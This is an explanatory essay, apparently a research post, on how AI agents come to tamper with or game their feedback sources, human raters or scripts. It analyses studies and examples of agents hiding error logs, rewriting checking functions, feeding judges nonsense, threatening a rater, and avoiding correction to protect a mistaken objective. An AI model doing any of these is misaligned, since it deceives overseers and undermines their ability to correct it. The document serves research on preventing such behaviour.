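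So the response function determines which behaviour is rewarded, and the source determines what that behaviour acts on and whether it manipulates a person. The false claim gives a human reader a false belief, but making the same claim to the script is closer to reward gaming, since the script applies a bad rule exactly as its author wrote it. A customer who later reads the message may believe it, but that is a side effect that the script's score gives the agent no incentive to bring about.

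### When the reader starts checking

Suppose the reader becomes more careful and runs the code before scoring it. She gives 0.1 to any message that claims a fix the code doesn't contain. The other two scores stay the same, so the honest message now gets her highest score, 0.9. The script still gives the false claim 1.0. The response functions no longer match, and an agent still training in the reader's room has a reason to change its behaviour. If training had already ended, both agents might go on making false claims.

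Her diagram also has an arrow from the code to her belief, which gives the agent an incentive to influence the code. If the agent sent its honest message but the code were as it would have been had the agent done nothing, the score would fall from 0.9 to 0.1.

The agent still has an incentive to influence her belief. Good work now raises the score because it convinces her that the work is good, and if she instead believed what she would have believed after "No change made", the score would be 0.2. An instrumental control incentive on a person's belief is therefore not evidence of manipulation by itself, because an honest agent has one too. But fixing the bug is now the highest-scoring way to affect her belief.

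She doesn't have to check everything. If she runs the code with probability q, the false claim earns 1 − 0.9q on average, which is less than 0.9 once q is above 1/9. In this example, checking about one message in eight is enough to make honesty earn more. With a more capable agent she might need help, and one proposal is to give human raters an AI assistant that points out errors and warns of attempts to manipulate them. Ward, Everitt and colleagues note in *Reward hacking from a causal perspective* that the rater is still on the path to the reward and the assistant now is too, so the agent has an incentive to deceive both. Similarly, they argue that tools that examine a network's internal workings may catch an agent planning to deceive someone, but rewarding the agent on their results gives it an incentive to obscure its reasoning.

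The same post suggests how to place the response function in a diagram. It adds *mechanism nodes*, which stand for the rules connecting ordinary nodes. One mechanism node is the person's feedback policy, meaning how she would respond to each behaviour. An arrow runs from it to the mechanism that produces the network's internal activity, because retraining under a different feedback policy would produce a different network. This node changes if she becomes careful, whereas an agent that deceives her on a particular afternoon changes her belief.

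### What a diagram leaves out

A path shows only that an incentive is possible. Suppose the reader scored every message 0.9. The diagram might still have arrows from the message to her belief and from her belief to the score, but changing her belief would not change the score, so the agent would have no incentive to influence her belief.

The arrows also don't measure the strength of an incentive. The diagram is the same whether the reader checks 5% of messages or 50%, even though lying earns the most reward at 5% and honesty does at 50%. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't be used to compare the strength of different incentives. So if one agent's path runs through a person and another's runs through a script, the diagrams don't show which agent has the stronger incentive to manipulate its source.

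The analysis also requires a diagram with the right arrows. Few people diagramming Super Mario would include a path from the player's moves to the game's code, although the bug described earlier creates one. Everitt and colleagues say that this problem is smaller than it might seem because many causal relationships follow from how the developers designed the system. This is more reassuring when the feedback comes from a script than when it comes from a person, since developers can read the script but have to guess how an engineer reaches her verdict.

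Data on messages and scores may not settle the question either. The hurried reader might form a belief about the code but base her score entirely on whether she spots the phrase "all tests passed". Her belief would then be a side effect, with no arrow to the score, even though her scores for the three messages would be the same. To find out, researchers would have to change her belief without changing the message. For example, they could have a colleague tell her that the tests had failed and see whether her score fell. An appendix to *Agent Incentives* makes the general point with two diagrams that give the same probabilities under every policy but different instrumental control incentives.

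*A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) offers an algorithm for drawing part of a causal influence diagram. The algorithm starts from a causal graph, which someone still has to supply, finds the variables that contribute value locally, and attaches value nodes to them.

The simple criterion covers one decision by one agent. If the reader adjusts how often she checks in response to what the agent does, she is making decisions too. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) describes multi-agent influence diagrams, which can represent this strategic interaction. The single-decision criterion can miss incentives in such cases. *Incentives from a causal perspective* gives the example of a common training set-up in which one network, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, scores them. The actor's utility is the critic's score, so under the single-decision criterion the actor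 has no incentive to influence the real reward. But the critic learns to predict that reward, so the actor ends up behaving as if it were trying to increase it.

Finally, the definition is about optimal policies, not about what a trained agent has learned to do.

### Incentives and intentions

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) ask instead why an agent chose its action. Roughly, an agent intended to cause an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for it, had that action been guaranteed to cause the same outcome. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intended to get the money, because he would have had no reason to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. He didn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still have wanted to start the fire if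 the car were going to burn anyway.

The hurried reader's false belief meets this condition. If she were guaranteed to believe that all the tests had passed, submitting "No change made" would also earn 1.0. By this definition, an agent that understood its situation and chose the false claim to get the score intended to give her that belief, while in the script's room it intended to produce a match.

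Ward and colleagues prove that intention has the same graphical criterion as an instrumental control incentive, which is that the outcome must lie on a path from decision to utility. But an instrumental control incentive concerns what would matter under any optimal policy, while an intention concerns the reasons behind a particular agent's policy and so depends on that agent's beliefs about the world. In another of their examples, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis didn't intend to kill the pedestrian, or to kill his uncle in that way. Similarly, an agent that believes the reader is a text-matching script could deceive her without intending to, even though her belief is on the path to its reward.

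Researchers can't easily inspect how an agent represents the world, so Ward and colleagues also propose a behavioural test. They guarantee an outcome and see whether the agent changes its behaviour, which they take as evidence that it intended the outcome. In the video game CoinRun, the coin usually lies at the far right of the level, and earlier researchers had trained one agent only on levels like this. When they placed the coin directly in front of this agent, it still went to the end of the level, so Ward and colleagues conclude that it did not intend to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places changed its route, so they conclude that it did intend to get the coin.

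They tried the same test on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. When a user asked whether to chew aspirin for a suspected heart attack, the model told them to call for help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already on the way, it recommended aspirin. By this test, GPT-4's first answer was intended to get an ambulance to the user.

The test can misidentify an agent's intentions. GPT-4 translated a French text on making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. More likely, the extra sentence drew attention to what the text was about. The same problem could arise when testing an agent in the reader's room, because telling the agent that the reader already believes the tests passed might also suggest that she is suspicious,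 or that somebody is running an experiment.

### Removing the path

If an incentive needs a path, one remedy is to train the agent as if the path weren't there. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) does this for *delicate* parts of the world, which are hard to write a reward for and which deliberate influence could easily harm, such as a person's political beliefs. The agent maximises only the effect of its actions that reaches the reward by other paths. To calculate this effect, the designers fix the delicate variable at the value it would have had under some default behaviour.

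In the simplest example, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1. The short path gives 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short path, earning 10. Under the path-specific objective, the designers calculate rewards as though the person were still on the path. The short path is then worth nothing even if the agent has pushed the person away, so the agent takes the long path and earns 1.

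A penalty for barging would also work here. With a penalty of 11, the ordinary agent's plan would earn −1. But the designers would have to know what to penalise and by how much, which is harder when the delicate variable is someone's opinions.

The agent still responds to the person, taking the short path if they have already fallen into the river. When Farquhar and colleagues made the agent choose at random 10% of the time, it sometimes barged by accident and then took advantage. It earned 1.43 on average, or 0.9 after the penalty for barging. According to *Reward hacking from a causal perspective*, an agent penalized for its impact tries not to influence the person, whereas an agent with a path-specific objective doesn't try to influence them.

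This is safe only if the delicate variable is *stable*, meaning that undirected behaviour is unlikely to damage it. Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in a simulated recommender where users grow more interested in whatever they see. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. Preferences drifted even when the recommendations were random.

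In the hurried reader's room, it is unclear which variable the designers should treat as delicate. The agent's message affects the score only through the reader's belief about the code. If the designers fixed that belief at its default value, all three messages would earn the same reward and the agent would learn nothing. They could instead treat her general trust in the agent as delicate, but not her judgement of today's code. This would remove the incentive to win her trust so that she checks less next month, but not the incentive to lie to her today.

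*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar division by time. Its method rewards each action only for its immediate result and for an overseer's estimate, made without seeing the outcome, of how useful the action will be later. Using the same graphical criterion, the paper proves that an ordinary reinforcement learning agent has a control incentive on every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has one only on the current state, the immediate reward and the overseer's approval.

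In one MONA experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The test-writing step was rewarded for valid and correct tests, but not for thorough coverage of the problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were trivial to pass. It received high training reward but did poorly on a separate set of high-quality tests. The model trained with MONA received less measured reward but did much better on the separate tests, because its test-writing step was no longer rewarded when the later code passed.

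The proof leaves the agent with an incentive to manipulate whatever supplies the approval. It has a control incentive on the approval whether the developers use a person, a hand-written function or another AI. If the overseer is a person, the agent can influence her approval by making her think that an action will turn out well.

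## Reward tampering with human and automated feedback

An agent might raise its reward by interfering with an overseer's approval or with other parts of the reward process. Everitt and colleagues classify reward tampering by which part the agent influences. In *reward function tampering*, the agent changes the rule that turns information about the world into a score. This includes *feedback tampering*, in which it interferes with the ratings or corrections that developers use to update the rule. In *input tampering*, it leaves the rule alone but feeds it false information.

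In *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, an earlier version of this work, Everitt and Hutter (2018) give separate examples for rewards from people and from programs. The table pairs some of these examples.

| What the agent influences | Through a person | Through software |
|---|---|---|
| The rule | An AI invents a drug that makes its supervisor happy and likely to approve of anything. | An agent that gets wireless updates writes its own, which always returns the maximum reward. |
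| The feedback that updates the rule | A robot that finds paper clips easier to make than pencils asks a leading question, and its supervisor answers "paper clips". | An AI that runs a city learns from residents' answers to a web form, and starts submitting the form itself. |
| The inputs to the rule | A robot hand hovers in front of an object so that it seems to be holding it. | A surveillance agent that earns reward for low crime short-circuits its cameras, so they show no crime. |

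The robot hand is the only one of these examples that has actually happened. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes how evaluators watching a video of a simulated hand sometimes believed it had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball.

Threats are harder to match with an equivalent for automated feedback. Everitt and Hutter imagine a household robot whose owner rewards it with a remote control that works only with her fingerprint and sends an encrypted signal. The robot takes her vinyl records hostage and breaks one whenever she gives less than the maximum reward. She presses the button knowing that the robot has behaved badly, so it hasn't changed her standards or misled her. A script can't be threatened, so this method works only on people, including anyone who could edit the script.

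For an agent that simply maximises the reward it receives, the formal result is the same for human and automated feedback. Everitt and Hutter prove that any sequence of events with the maximum reward at every step is optimal for such an agent, however it got the reward. They prove this separately for a programmed reward function and for a person who gives the reward by hand. The source starts to matter when designers try to build an agent that has no reason to tamper.

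### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues test their ideas on a small gridworld, where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around by walking into them. The designer wants diamonds in a goal area, and no rocks. At each time step, the agent's reward is

R = Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area).

The reward function has two settings, one for diamonds and one for rocks, and each is either +1 or −1. When the grid is in state Sₜ, the observed reward is R(Sₜ; Θₜ), where Θₜ is the pair of settings at time t. The intended reward is R(Sₜ; Θ*), where Θ* is the pair the designer intends, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks.

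The agent starts with these settings the wrong way round, so it earns reward for rocks. If it walks past a user, she corrects the settings. The agent can also flip each setting itself by standing on that setting's tile in the grid.

Suppose the agent can bring one rock, one diamond or both to the goal area. Its reward per time step would be:

| Settings | Rock only | Diamond only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
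| Initial (rock +1, diamond −1) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Intended (rock −1, diamond +1) | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| After tampering (both +1) | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A standard agent maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ) over time. Its actions affect the settings as well as the objects, so it can aim for the highest number in the table by making both settings +1 and collecting both objects. To get both settings to +1, it can either avoid the user and flip the diamond setting, or visit her and then flip the rock setting back. Its observed reward is 2, but its intended reward is 0, the same as for an empty goal area.

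The numbers alone don't show that this is tampering. The tiles would look like switches in a puzzle to someone who didn't know what they stood for. Everitt and colleagues say that it counts as tampering only because the designer treats these tiles as the reward function and assumes that the agent will leave them alone and won't avoid the user. The table would be exactly the same if an automatic updater replaced the user and loaded the correct settings.

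A second version of the gridworld covers input tampering. The agent and the reward function receive only a view of the four tiles to the agent's upper right. The agent can add fake diamonds to this view by visiting certain tiles, which is like taping small pictures to a camera lens. A standard agent fills its view with fake diamonds and walks to the goal area. The reward function still counts diamonds by the right rule, but its count includes the fake ones.

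An agent that shares a camera with its reward function has some reason not to tamper with the image, because it may need an accurate view to navigate. Everitt and colleagues note that the net incentive to tamper is stronger when the agent and the reward function have separate views. A human rater normally has a separate view, so an agent could send her an edited screenshot and keep the original, whereas an agent that garbles the terminal output it shares with a script may be unable to debug its own code. But a script can have a separate view too, for example if it reads only a summary file that the agent writes.

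### Raters who see only part of the work

An agent can mislead a rater who sees only part of what it does, without faking anything. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse an agent that installs graphics drivers and then tries to install CUDA, a toolkit for programming graphics chips. The rater sees only a log, and the agent can add `2>/dev/null` to its command to discard any error messages. A log that mentions only the drivers could mean that the agent stopped there, or that the CUDA installation failed and the agent hid the error.

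The drivers are worth 1 to the rater and CUDA is worth another 10. A failed CUDA installation lowers the value by 5, and hiding the failure lowers it by another r. Suppose r is 1, the installation works half the time, and the rater thinks the two explanations for a quiet log are equally likely. She values a log that reports success at 11 and a log with an error at −4. She values a quiet log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5), or −2.

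| Policy | Average true value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Install only the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| Try CUDA and show any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide any error | 3 | 4.5 |

An agent trained on her judgements learns to hide errors, because hiding an error raises her valuation of the log from −4 to −2, even though its true value falls to −5. A simulation with these probabilities gave the same result.

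Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. The rater's overestimation error for an outcome is the value she assigns minus the true value, or zero if she hasn't overestimated it. A policy shows deceptive inflation if, compared with the policy that is truly best, it has a higher average overestimation error and looks better to her. In the example, hiding errors makes her overestimate by 3 whenever the installation fails, or by 1.5 on average, while showing them gives an overestimation error of 0. Hiding errors also looks better to her, at 4.5 against 3.5, so the policy meets both conditions.

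This incentive disappears only if the rater is very suspicious. If she thinks that a quiet log hides an error with probability q, she values it at 1 − q(5 + r). This exceeds −4, the value of a visible error, whenever q is below 5/(5 + r). With r = 1, she would have to be more than 83% sure that a quiet log hides an error before the agent did better by showing the error. If she didn't mind concealment in itself, so that r = 0, only certainty would remove the incentive.

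A rater's suspicion can also cause bad behaviour. Suppose the CUDA installation works only 10% of the time and the rater is 90% sure that a quiet log hides an error. The agent should install the drivers and stop, which is worth 1, but the rater values this at −4.4. Trying CUDA openly is worth −2.5, and the rater values it correctly. The agent therefore attempts the installation, even though it usually fails, because this looks better to the rater. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*, in which the agent reduces the rater's underestimation of its work by doing worse work.

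Suppose a given state always produces the same observation, one policy looks best but isn't truly best, and another is truly best but doesn't look best. They prove that the first policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to the second.

The definition of deceptive inflation doesn't require the agent to understand the rater. In the interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Filan (2024) asked Emmons, who co-wrote the paper that defines the term, about an agent whose action happens to give someone a false belief. Emmons replied that the definition deliberately leaves out the agent's internal reasoning, so an agent that learns to hide errors by trial and error meets it. He compared hiding errors to sweeping dirt under the couch as a child so that his parents would think the house was clean and he could go out to play.

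A script that gave each log the same value as the rater does would therefore teach the agent to hide errors too. Lang and Forré also mention an experiment in which a language model edited a file without a simulated evaluator's knowledge, and the evaluator then credited the model with completing a checklist.

Unlike the script, the rater might grow more suspicious after discovering a hidden error. If her suspicion rose from 50% to 90%, the agent would no longer benefit from hiding errors. Lang and colleagues rule out such changes in their model by assuming that the rater's internal state doesn't change. They also assume that her observations depend only on the state of the environment, which excludes an agent that simply tells her the installation worked.

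### Agents with no reason to tamper

Developers could try to protect the source with isolation or encryption. Everitt and colleagues don't expect these defences to work indefinitely as agents become more capable, so they look for ways to change what the agent maximises. They describe how four designs would behave in the first gridworld, compared with a standard agent:

| Agent | Reward function it uses to judge future states | Behaviour |
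|---|---|---|
| Standard | Whichever one is in place at the time | Tampers with the settings and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Current reward function, allowing for later changes | The one in place now | Avoids the user and the setting tiles, and collects rocks |
| Current reward function, ignoring later changes | The one in place now | Passes the user, leaves the setting tiles alone and collects diamonds |
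| Direct learning | The intended one, as far as it can tell | Goes to the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |
| Counterfactual | The one that would be in place if it had followed a safe policy | Predicts the user's correction and collects diamonds |

With *current-reward-function optimisation*, the agent at time k maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ) instead of R(Sₜ; Θₜ), so it scores every imagined future by the settings at time k. Flipping the diamond setting no longer helps, because a diamond still scores −1 under the current settings. Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on programs that can rewrite their own code.

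The agent's later actions will follow whatever settings are in place by then. If the agent takes a future change into account when planning, it expects to collect diamonds after the user's correction, which is a loss under its current settings. It therefore has a reason to avoid her and protect its mistaken objective. If it ignores the change, it plans as though it will always collect rocks, so it has no reason to avoid her. Once she corrects the settings, it plans for diamonds, but it may have to remove rocks it has already pushed into the goal area.

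Designers who mainly fear accidental damage to the reward function might choose the agent that protects it, but those who want to correct it later need the agent that ignores changes. Everitt and colleagues suggest that familiar learning algorithms may already differ in this way: some variants of SARSA, which learns the value of the actions it actually goes on to take, may take changes into account, while Q-learning, which assumes that it will act optimally afterwards, may ignore them.

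A *direct learning* agent treats the intended reward function, Θ*, as an unknown fact and the user's feedback as evidence about it. The agent can't change Θ* by influencing the feedback, just as a doctor can't change a patient's blood type by altering the test result. Its only reason to influence the evidence is to learn more. If it knows that the user's correction is trustworthy, it goes straight to her, and it would not learn from a source it knew was unreliable. But wanting more evidence can also cause trouble, as in Everitt and colleagues' example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user about her preferences.

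This agent also needs to know how the feedback relates to what the user wants. It never observes the intended reward, so it can't learn this relationship from experience, and the designer has to specify it. If the designer wrongly assumes that the user always gives sensible feedback, the agent may treat a rating given under threat as evidence of what the user wants. Other mistaken assumptions may lead it to dismiss a valid correction.

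Lang and Forré propose modeling what the rater believes as one way to specify the relationship. If she praises the hovering robot hand and the developers know she thinks it grasped the ball, they can treat her praise as evidence that she likes grasping. The model of her belief lists how strongly she thinks each relevant feature is present, rather than assigning a probability to every possible course of events.

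Even an exact model of the rater may not prevent the agent from hiding errors. When CUDA installs successfully, the log looks the same whether or not the agent would have hidden an error. The learning system therefore can't infer from her ratings how she values the two kinds of success separately, and the reward function it infers could give a large bonus for installing with errors hidden. In simulations, Lang and colleagues gave the system a correct model of how the rater interprets logs. It found the best policy in three of four cases, though they attribute one of these to luck. In the remaining case, the 50% example above, it still hid errors.

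A *counterfactual* agent predicts what settings the user would have chosen if it had followed some safe policy, such as going straight to her and staying there. It then uses those settings to judge what it actually does. Changing the real settings doesn't change the predicted ones. The designer doesn't have to specify how feedback relates to the intended reward, because the agent can learn how corrections usually happen. It might learn this about an automatic updater by running the program a few times, but with a person it has to predict how she would have responded to an encounter that never took place. It may also ignore a real correction if the user wouldn't have made it under the safe policy.

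These designs prevent tampering with the reward function but not with its inputs. To address input tampering, Everitt and colleagues discuss *belief-based rewards*, which apply the reward function to the agent's internal estimate of the state instead of the camera image. In the second gridworld, the agent sees the real diamond before it adds any fake ones, and it can clear its view later. Training a model to predict what the agent will see therefore encourages the model to track the real diamond. A reward function that correctly interprets this part of the model can reward the agent for moving the real diamond but not for adding fake ones.

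A network's beliefs may be hard to read correctly. A network might represent 90% confidence that a diamond is in the goal area as (0.9, 0.1) at first and as (0.1, 0.9) after more training. A program can take these numbers as input, but someone has to work out what they mean. A human rater would need them translated into something like "the diamond is probably behind the wall", and the translation could mislead her as the original picture did. Lang and colleagues connect this to the unsolved problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows about things its overseer can't see.

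None of these remedies changes the incentives of an agent trained with ordinary policy-gradient updates, which use the reward the agent receives. Everitt and Hutter think an agent probably has to predict outcomes separately from evaluating them if it is to optimise its current reward function. In 2018 they described how to optimise the current reward function without an explicit model of the environment as an open problem.

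### When the source does more than give scores

The guarantees for these agents depend on assumptions about the reward function, or about the user's data in the case of direct learning:

- *Private*: it has no direct effect on the rest of the world.
- *Uninformative*: it gives the agent no information about how the world will change.
- *State-based*: the score for a state doesn't depend on which reward function, or what data, exists at the time.

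The current-reward-function agent that ignores later changes needs only privacy and state-based rewards. The other agents in the gridworld also need the feedback source to be uninformative. Everitt and colleagues say that many real situations may not fully satisfy these assumptions, and people are especially likely to violate them.

A feedback source is private if changing how it scores the agent affects nothing else. Suppose a coding agent fixes four bugs a week, gets one point for each under today's rule, and finds a way to raise this to two. If the source is a script that only computes scores, the agent still fixes four bugs. If the source is an engineer, the agent has to make her care more about bugs, and she might then also give it more server time, which would let it fix ten. The same would be true of a script whose scores also determined how much server time the agent got.

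| Source | Bugs fixed after the change | Score for a standard agent | Score under today's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script that only computes scores | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Engineer who also assigns server time | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Script whose scores determine server time | 10 | 20 | 10 |

Without the change, every score would be 4. A standard agent gains from changing any of the sources. An agent that optimises the current reward function gains nothing from changing the isolated script, as the theory predicts, but it does gain from changing the engineer's standards, because the current function also counts the six extra bugs. In the diagram, a path runs from the agent's action to her standards, then to her decision about the server, the bugs and the reward. Ignoring later changes to the reward function doesn't remove this path.

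So this remedy can work for a script and fail for a person even when a standard agent has an incentive to tamper with both. The outcome depends on what else the source affects, and the remedy fails for the connected script in the same way as for the engineer. Automated checks often have such connections, for example when a test result determines whether code goes live. Everitt and colleagues give another example, in which an agent changes its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate with them. This could happen if two companies' purchasing agents could read each other's reward files.

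Developers can isolate a script by running a second copy whose output goes only to the training process. They can't copy the engineer, but they can hire a rater who has no other role in the project and scores the work through a web form. If the agent changes her opinions about code, she may still take the new opinions to her next job, though this hardly matters for an agent that only fixes bugs. Such isolation is much less plausible when the raters are the agent's own users. A shopping assistant that changes what its users like changes both their ratings and what they buy.

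Direct learning requires private data. A rating typed into a form has little effect beyond training, but researchers also learn what people want from demonstrations and ordinary actions. If the user demonstrates the task by pushing a diamond into the goal area, she provides evidence and also does part of the work. An agent that already knows she wants diamonds might then ask for another demonstration just to get another diamond moved.

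People also give an agent useful information, because knowing what they want helps it predict what they will do. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent might modify its reward function to see how the user reacts, if her reaction would reveal something useful. An agent has nothing new to learn from a fixed script after reading the code, but it might learn what the company is planning from a script that downloads new settings each morning.

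State-based rewards fail if the feedback source scores changes to itself. The engineer might object to any future in which an agent had talked her out of her standards. This would discourage manipulation but also give the agent a reason to keep her colleagues from changing her mind with good arguments. A programmer can create the same problem by making a script return 0 whenever its file has changed. An agent that judges the future by today's script would then have a reason not to edit the script, but also a reason to block legitimate updates. This is true even if the agent ignores how an update would change its later actions.

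Human feedback poses a more basic difficulty, because an agent that optimises the current reward function has to apply it to futures that haven't happened. The agent can run a script on simulated results, but it has no program that produces the engineer's scores. Everitt and Hutter point out that the agent may not know how she assigns scores or what she observes, and that very different accounts of what she values can fit the same scores, especially if some are corrupted. They conclude that most of the remedies for a programmed reward function are unavailable when a person gives the reward directly.

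A reward model trained on her judgements restores some of them, because the agent can apply it to imagined futures and developers can isolate it. An agent that used the current reward model to evaluate those futures would gain nothing by corrupting next month's ratings, provided the ratings affected only later reward models. But the reward model also learns its raters' mistakes, so one trained on ratings of logs might still score logs with hidden CUDA errors above logs with visible ones.

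## When a learner can discover that influencing the source pays

A coding agent's polite notes might gradually lead the engineer who scores its work to check less of it, but if each update uses only that day's score, training never links the notes to the higher scores that follow. If a script scores the agent instead, and the agent can edit the test file, tampering could raise its score within seconds. Even if the eventual gain is the same in both cases, the agent scored by the script is much more likely to discover it.

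### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

Krueger and colleagues say an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance, revealed if a capable learner with enough experience would learn it, and pursued if the learner actually does it. An incentive that is present but not revealed is *hidden*.

One of their examples is a recommender that developers judge by how accurately it predicts clicks. Some kinds of user are easier to predict than others, so the recommender has an incentive to drive the rest away, which would improve its accuracy. If training credits each recommendation only with the current user's click, the learner gets no credit for making tomorrow's audience more predictable, and the incentive stays hidden. A process that compared whole recommenders over several weeks could reveal it. Even then, a recommender might not drive users away, perhaps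 because it can't work out which articles do so, or because changing the interests of those who stay works better.

Krueger and colleagues call this *auto-induced distributional shift*, meaning that an algorithm's behaviour changes the distribution of its future inputs. The algorithm can change who uses the system or what the users like. The shift can also be welcome, as when a collision alert makes drivers brake and prevents the crash it predicted.

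### What the learner needs

Training makes manipulation more likely when the agent manipulates the source, scores above average and gets credit for what it did. For an agent to learn this reliably, six conditions usually have to hold. Each can fail while the other five are met:

1. The agent can influence the source during training. If the tests sit in an editable folder only after release, the agent gets no practice at overwriting them.
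2. The agent sometimes tries it, by chance or because prior knowledge suggests it. If a script passes any answer that contains a certain 20-character string, an agent that never writes the string learns nothing about it.
3. The gain arrives within the span over which training credits the action. The engineer's growing trust falls outside this span if each note is credited only with its own score.
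4. Manipulation beats the alternatives. Overwriting one test might earn 0.5 because a second test still fails, while honest work earns 0.6.
5. If manipulation pays only at certain times, the agent can tell when. Suppose the test folder is writable in one task out of ten, and a failed attempt to overwrite it scores 0. An agent that can't see the permissions earns 0.1 on average by trying.
6. The agent has the capacity to carry it out. A small model may stumble on the idea of faking a test report but be unable to write one that the script can read.

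Whether an agent can gain from manipulation depends on its access to the source, how much reward manipulation earns, and whether it has some sign of when manipulation will work. The length of time over which training credits actions for later rewards affects whether the agent can discover this gain even in principle, and exploration and capacity affect whether it does so in an actual run. A model can also have learned to manipulate in other training tasks, in which case it need not learn to do so from the current source.

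### The starting probability

In the earlier example with three actions, the policy had one adjustable number per action, and the expected push on each number was proportional to the action's probability times the gap between its reward and the policy's average reward. Suppose manipulation gets a reward of 1.0 and every other action gets 0.6. A policy that manipulates with probability p then has an average reward of 0.6 + 0.4p, and the expected push towards manipulation is proportional to 0.4p(1 − p). This is about 0.00004 when p is 0.0001 and 0.019 when p is 0.05, so the push is 475 times as strong in the second case, although the rewards are the same.

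The gap matters more over a whole run, because each update that raises the probability of manipulation also makes the next increase larger. With one alternative action, a learning rate of 0.1 and updates that follow the average, the probability takes about 310 updates to rise from 0.05 to 0.5, but about 125,000 if it starts at 0.0001.

An agent is much more likely to try a rare behaviour than to learn it. If it manipulates with probability 0.0001 per episode, it has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰) of doing so at least once in 10,000 episodes, but one success in that many episodes barely changes its policy.

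Real models can start this low. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small language model on maths problems, using AI judges that compared its answers with the correct ones. Some of these judges accept nonsense, such as a lone "{". Before training, only 19 of the model's 174,760 answers, or about one in 9,200, fell into any of 14 categories known to fool such judges. In one run against a vulnerable judge, the model produced five such answers out of 76,800 and never learned to exploit the judge.

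Lyu and colleagues then raised the model's starting probability of producing exploits by fine-tuning it on its own correct answers, some of them replaced by strings that fool judges. Exploits became established in 12 of the next 33 runs. For each exploit, they had multiplied how often the model produced it by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 runs, the exploit with the highest product was the first to become established, while the one the judge accepted most often came first in only six. Doubling the product roughly halved the number of steps an exploit took to become established.

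In this product, the agent's habits determine how often it tries an exploit, and the source's response function determines how often the exploit works. Two of the judges, which were used to train copies of the same starting models, show how much the second factor can matter. The judge that was more accurate on ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%) accepted "{" as correct on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the other. On hard problems, the model learned to exploit the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one of three.

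Pretraining makes an agent more likely to find ways to influence the source. An agent that began with random keystrokes would almost never type a command that overwrites a test file. A pretrained language model has read many such commands and many discussions of how people cheat on tests, and it can reason its way to a trick it has never seen rewarded.

How much this helps depends on the model. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle in one file and a checking function in another, and let them edit both. Only two of eight off-the-shelf models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. The researchers then fine-tuned the others on about 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model, which had cheated in 1.2% of them. Most of the fine-tuned models then learned to cheat, and two did so on more than 80% of problems at their peak, but Llama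 3.1 8B still almost never cheated.

The examples also affected how the models cheated. A model that had seen them almost always rewrote the checking function to return "true". A smaller model that had learned to cheat without them instead changed the puzzle's target number to one it could reach. Both models could have changed the target number, but the examples had made rewriting the checker much easier to find.

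EleutherAI, an AI research group, had more trouble getting models to cheat. Its *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit, which models could deduce from hints in the problem descriptions. Models from the Qwen 3 family learned to use the exploits very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for some. The exploits were rewarded with or without that request, which mainly changed what the models tried.

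Developers may also underestimate how likely an exploit is while it is still rare. EleutherAI has tried to estimate this likelihood by fine-tuning a copy of a model on exploits, then giving the original model the beginnings of the copy's reasoning. Early in training, these estimates are too low by orders of magnitude.

A low starting probability doesn't always protect a source for long. In Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), the company asked a one-billion-parameter model for stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded one word in each run.

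| Rewarded word | Stories containing it at the start | Steps until half contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

Even "Tuesday" had reached 47.7% when the run ended at step 100. "Forgotten" was initially 25 times as common as "copper" but reached 50% about four times as fast, so starting frequency mattered much less than in the gradient calculation. That calculation gives each action its own number, whereas a network uses the same parameters for all its stories, so learning to mention copper in one story can make the network more likely to mention it in others.

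Too little exploration can also keep an agent that already manipulates its source from discovering that honest work would earn more reward. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), which revisits a set of simple gridworld tasks, attributes persistent hacking to models that are competent enough to settle on a locally rewarding strategy before they discover the safe one.

### Competition from honest work

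The push towards manipulation depends on how much more reward manipulation gets than the policy's average. In the example above, the push would be a quarter as large if honest work got a reward of 0.9, and zero if it got 1.0.

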